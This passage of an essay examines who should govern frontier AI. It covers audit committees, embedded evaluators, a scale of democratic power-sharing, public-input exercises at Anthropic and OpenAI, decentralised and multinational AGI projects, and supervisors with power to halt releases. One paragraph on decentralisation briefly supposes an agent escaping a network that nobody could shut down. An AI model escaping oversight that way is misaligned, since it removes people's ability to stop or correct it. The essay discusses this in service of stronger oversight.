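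The board committee has the most authority of any layer, but its independence depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. A committee there might persuade him or could embarrass him by resigning, but it couldn't overrule him for long.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Such a law would greatly improve the arrangement if it also specified who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad report. For now the government is moving slowly in that direction, if at all. In June, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move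 towards lighter regulation. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal agencies, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

### A desk inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had made a more demanding promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could read internal messages and watch a training run as it happened, while an ordinary auditor might see only documents the company had prepared.

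Amodei compared placing evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the access but say that the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can also follow known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally act against the bank, for example by blocking a dividend. Access alone gives an evaluator none of these protections or powers.

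That criticism is fair, but it slightly undervalues access. Governments and journalists can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of, and an evaluator who is free to publish could tell them. Supervisors can also fail to use the powers they have. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

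### How much power do companies share with the public?

The arrangements described so far mostly add experts. Some companies have also invited members of the public to help decide how their models should behave. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging such exercises, which they call the Democracy Levels. It borrows from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine. Here it passes from a company, or any other body that could decide alone, to a democratic process. Suppose a company needs rules on whether its AI may try to persuade people:

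- At L0 the company writes the rules alone.
- At L1 a group representing the public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes.
- At L2 the group writes rules that take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure it fixed in advance.
- At L3 the rules are binding, provided that they are feasible and within the group's remit.
- At L4 the company has also promised to start a binding process whenever a stated event occurs, such as the launch of a new model.
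- At L5 democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, with checks on one another.

The level applies to one kind of decision at a time, so a high level on a small question may mean little.

A high level also doesn't make a process democratic. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, because its rulings bind the company, but its members don't represent the public. Meta's Community Forums aim to represent the public but reach only L1, because they only inform the company's decisions. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of a process, including whether its members are representative and well informed. They warn that giving a poor process binding power can lock in a bad decision.

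### What changed in the models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution, the written list of principles that Anthropic uses in training a model. In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used the online platform Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording to work in training, and trained a research model on the result.

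It compared this model with one trained on a constitution written by its own staff. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This counts against the technocratic worry that public input would make a model noticeably less capable, though the comparison used small research models that customers never saw.

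Anthropic added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude models, to encourage respect for the rights of disabled people, but its staff chose which principle to adopt. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise in the move from L0 to L1. If Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them, the same exercise might have reached L2. A binding promise to adopt the principles would have made it L3.

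OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme, also from 2023, gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications, $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave. One team asked people about the values behind their answers to difficult questions, and others experimented with online deliberation. The programme produced prototypes and led OpenAI to form a new team to develop them, but no rule from it is known to have gone directly into a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues mention the programme without giving it a level. L1 would be generous, because OpenAI had made no promise about what it would do with the results.

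A later exercise had a clearer effect. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge possible chatbot answers. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in some of the places where the two differed. This exercise also belongs at L1, because OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

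All these exercises came late in the development process. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI system into stages at which people could make collective decisions. The first decision is whether to build the system for a given purpose at all. Later decisions concern the data, its labels, the model's design and the goals of its training. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public mainly about how a model should behave, after deciding by themselves to build it. This fits Lazar and Pascal's distinction between democratic inputs and democratic control.

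Ovadya and colleagues think companies should share more power even when no law requires it, partly because companies can act faster than governments and know more about their systems. They say the moral case is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. The decision to train an AGI would meet all three conditions. But a company can usually drop a commitment it imposed on itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, so the higher levels of power-sharing probably need a contract or a law that outsiders can enforce.

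### AGI with no owner

Some proposals for AGI would replace AI companies instead of supervising them. In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) complain that a few large corporations dominate AI and serve their own stakeholders. They propose an open market in which independent developers sell AI services. A distributed ledger, a shared record kept by many computers, would take the place of a central operator. Their example is SingularityNET, which Goertzel helped create. The market would be mostly democratic, with a limited role for what they call "benevolent stewardship" by experts.

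Goertzel has two reasons for wanting AGI to be decentralised. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes software for building AGI, quotes his view that decentralised infrastructure makes it less likely that any one party will gain "autocratic power" over AGI. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) hypothesises that AGI with a democratic, decentralised basis is more likely to develop advanced ethics. Nobody has built an AGI, so there is no evidence yet for this hypothesis.

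An engineer would probably object that AI is becoming more centralised. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, because more computing power makes them more capable. Whoever owns the data centre can switch the system off or copy it, regardless of what the ledger records. If the network did manage without a central owner, nobody could shut it down when an agent escaped. Stewards with limited powers might be able to, but only if they had enough power to exceed those limits.

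A democrat should worry about who gets to take part, because developers and customers aren't the public, and many blockchain projects give more votes to people who hold more tokens. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Goertzel as critical of both the centralised democratic state and corporate monopolies. Spreading power among a network's users might protect them from a dictator, but it would give non-users no more say than Google does. A parliament might also be unable to ban the network.

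### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores nearly the opposite approach, in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would build advanced AI together. Belfield compares this project to the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, which the United States leads, while allies share the costs and get access according to what they contribute. Belfield prefers this comparison to the common one with CERN, the European physics laboratory.

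The allies would contribute industrial capacity as well as money. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Even so, Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, because equal votes could cause deadlock or leave the US outvoted. Allies and companies could object ("voice") and, if that failed, leave ("exit").

Belfield uses his own judgement to rank this partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to the American project for security, and last for feasibility. The argument about misuse seems the strongest, because a government would find it harder to turn an AGI against its own citizens if several partner governments could see what it was doing. The Manhattan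 Project was kept secret even from most of Congress.

Technocrats could object that this partnership would make the experts worse at their jobs. Keeping out foreign spies might require researchers to work in windowless rooms, accept intrusive checks on their private lives and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield concedes that such rules would probably harm recruitment and slow research. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the 1950s, it helped convince American planners that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles when it wasn't.

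A democratic objection is that only American voters could remove the main decision-maker. Dutch or Japanese voters could at most elect a government that withdrew, and by then the project might already have built AGI with the help of their countries' money and machines. An ally's withdrawal would have the most effect early on, when few people know enough about the project to object.

One of Belfield's technical ideas could help with this, although he discusses it as part of a separate agreement on chips. Designers could build advanced chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic key. Each ally would then have a veto that didn't depend on American goodwill. The chips would need years of development, and the US government would have to accept them. But checking chips is at least easier than checking what a model can do. As Rost explains, nuclear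 inspectors can count centrifuges, while tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

### A government with an expiry date

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider what should happen if the first AGI project becomes far more powerful than everyone else. AGI might improve itself so quickly that whoever controlled it could disarm every army and run most of the economy. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended that. They think this possibility favours a project with several features:

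- A coalition of democratic countries runs it, not a company or a single state.
- The arrangement is temporary, and its members must renegotiate it after a fixed number of years.
- Each member has a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get far more influence per person than large ones.
- Countries outside the coalition receive large benefits and believable promises that the project will respect their independence.

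They don't claim that such a project would be best overall, since other considerations might outweigh these. Each country's votes are fixed because AGI could allow rapid population growth, perhaps through digital citizens, and a country might otherwise gain power by creating voters.

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, has been proposed as a precedent for a temporary arrangement. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American member 61% of the votes, and permanent agreements with a smaller American share took effect in 1973. So a dominant country can agree to give up some control later. But the United States could see that other countries would build their own satellites if it refused, while a coalition with the only superintelligence would have no such rivals.

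MacAskill and Hadshar use arithmetic to show why several governments are safer than one. Suppose each leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders had to conspire to seize the project, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, this calculation assumes independence. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis or political movement that turned all four countries authoritarian together, the risk would be at least 5%, about 30 times as high. A reader commented on the note that like-minded factions in different democracies could similarly create a single point of failure.

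Technocrats object instead that governments might be worse than the companies at keeping an AGI under control, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge, and that a committee of governments could also be slower. The coalition could delegate emergency powers in advance, as legislatures do, but delegating every technical judgement about what the AGI should learn would be harder, and those judgements might matter just as much.

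The democratic objection concerns both the membership and the deadline. The eight likely members that MacAskill and Hadshar list, including the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, have about 9% of the world's people. They argue that including everyone else would add little moral diversity and might strengthen authoritarianism. Even if that were true, the other 91% would be subject to a power that doesn't answer to them. A deadline limits a government only if someone else can make it leave, and here the people who would have to give up power would control a superintelligence.

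### Giving a supervisor the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with something much smaller. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and to answer for it if they don't. They propose three measures:

- Every important decision has a named owner, and the company records who challenged it and how the owner replied.
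- An independent team inside each company can halt certain actions, such as very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. A pooled fund pays the team, so no company pays its own supervisor.
- Each company publishes how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to check it.

The third measure matters if models arrive faster than anyone can review them. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to check each. The first review ends six months after its model is finished, but each later review starts further behind, and the fifth ends 14 months after its model is finished. The company might hire more reviewers or build more slowly, and outsiders could at least see that it needed to do one or the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a long review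 can still be a bad one, so the figures are warning signs, not measures of safety.

A company could publish its decision owners and review times next week without anyone's permission. The power to stop would need a contract that took effect once enough companies had signed, so that none had to slow down alone. Legislation would come later. Bank supervision in the United States developed in a similar order, with New York's banks examining one another through a private clearing house before the law took over. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

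A technocrat could reply that fear of blame makes people worse at judging risk. Surgeons whose death rates are public may refuse the sickest patients, and a supervisor whose name is on a decision may stop a valuable model because they would be blamed for any harm it caused but not for the medicines it would have found. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging people by how carefully they decided, whatever the result. That would help, but a supervisor might still expect an angry public to look only at the result.

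The democratic objection is that almost everyone who can refuse approval under this plan is an expert. The supervisors answer to an independent body that doesn't exist yet, the public gets a summary of each decision, and elected politicians gain real power only once the law is in place. The plan also lets the companies decide whether to build AGI, unless a parliament requires its own approval as well as the supervisor's.
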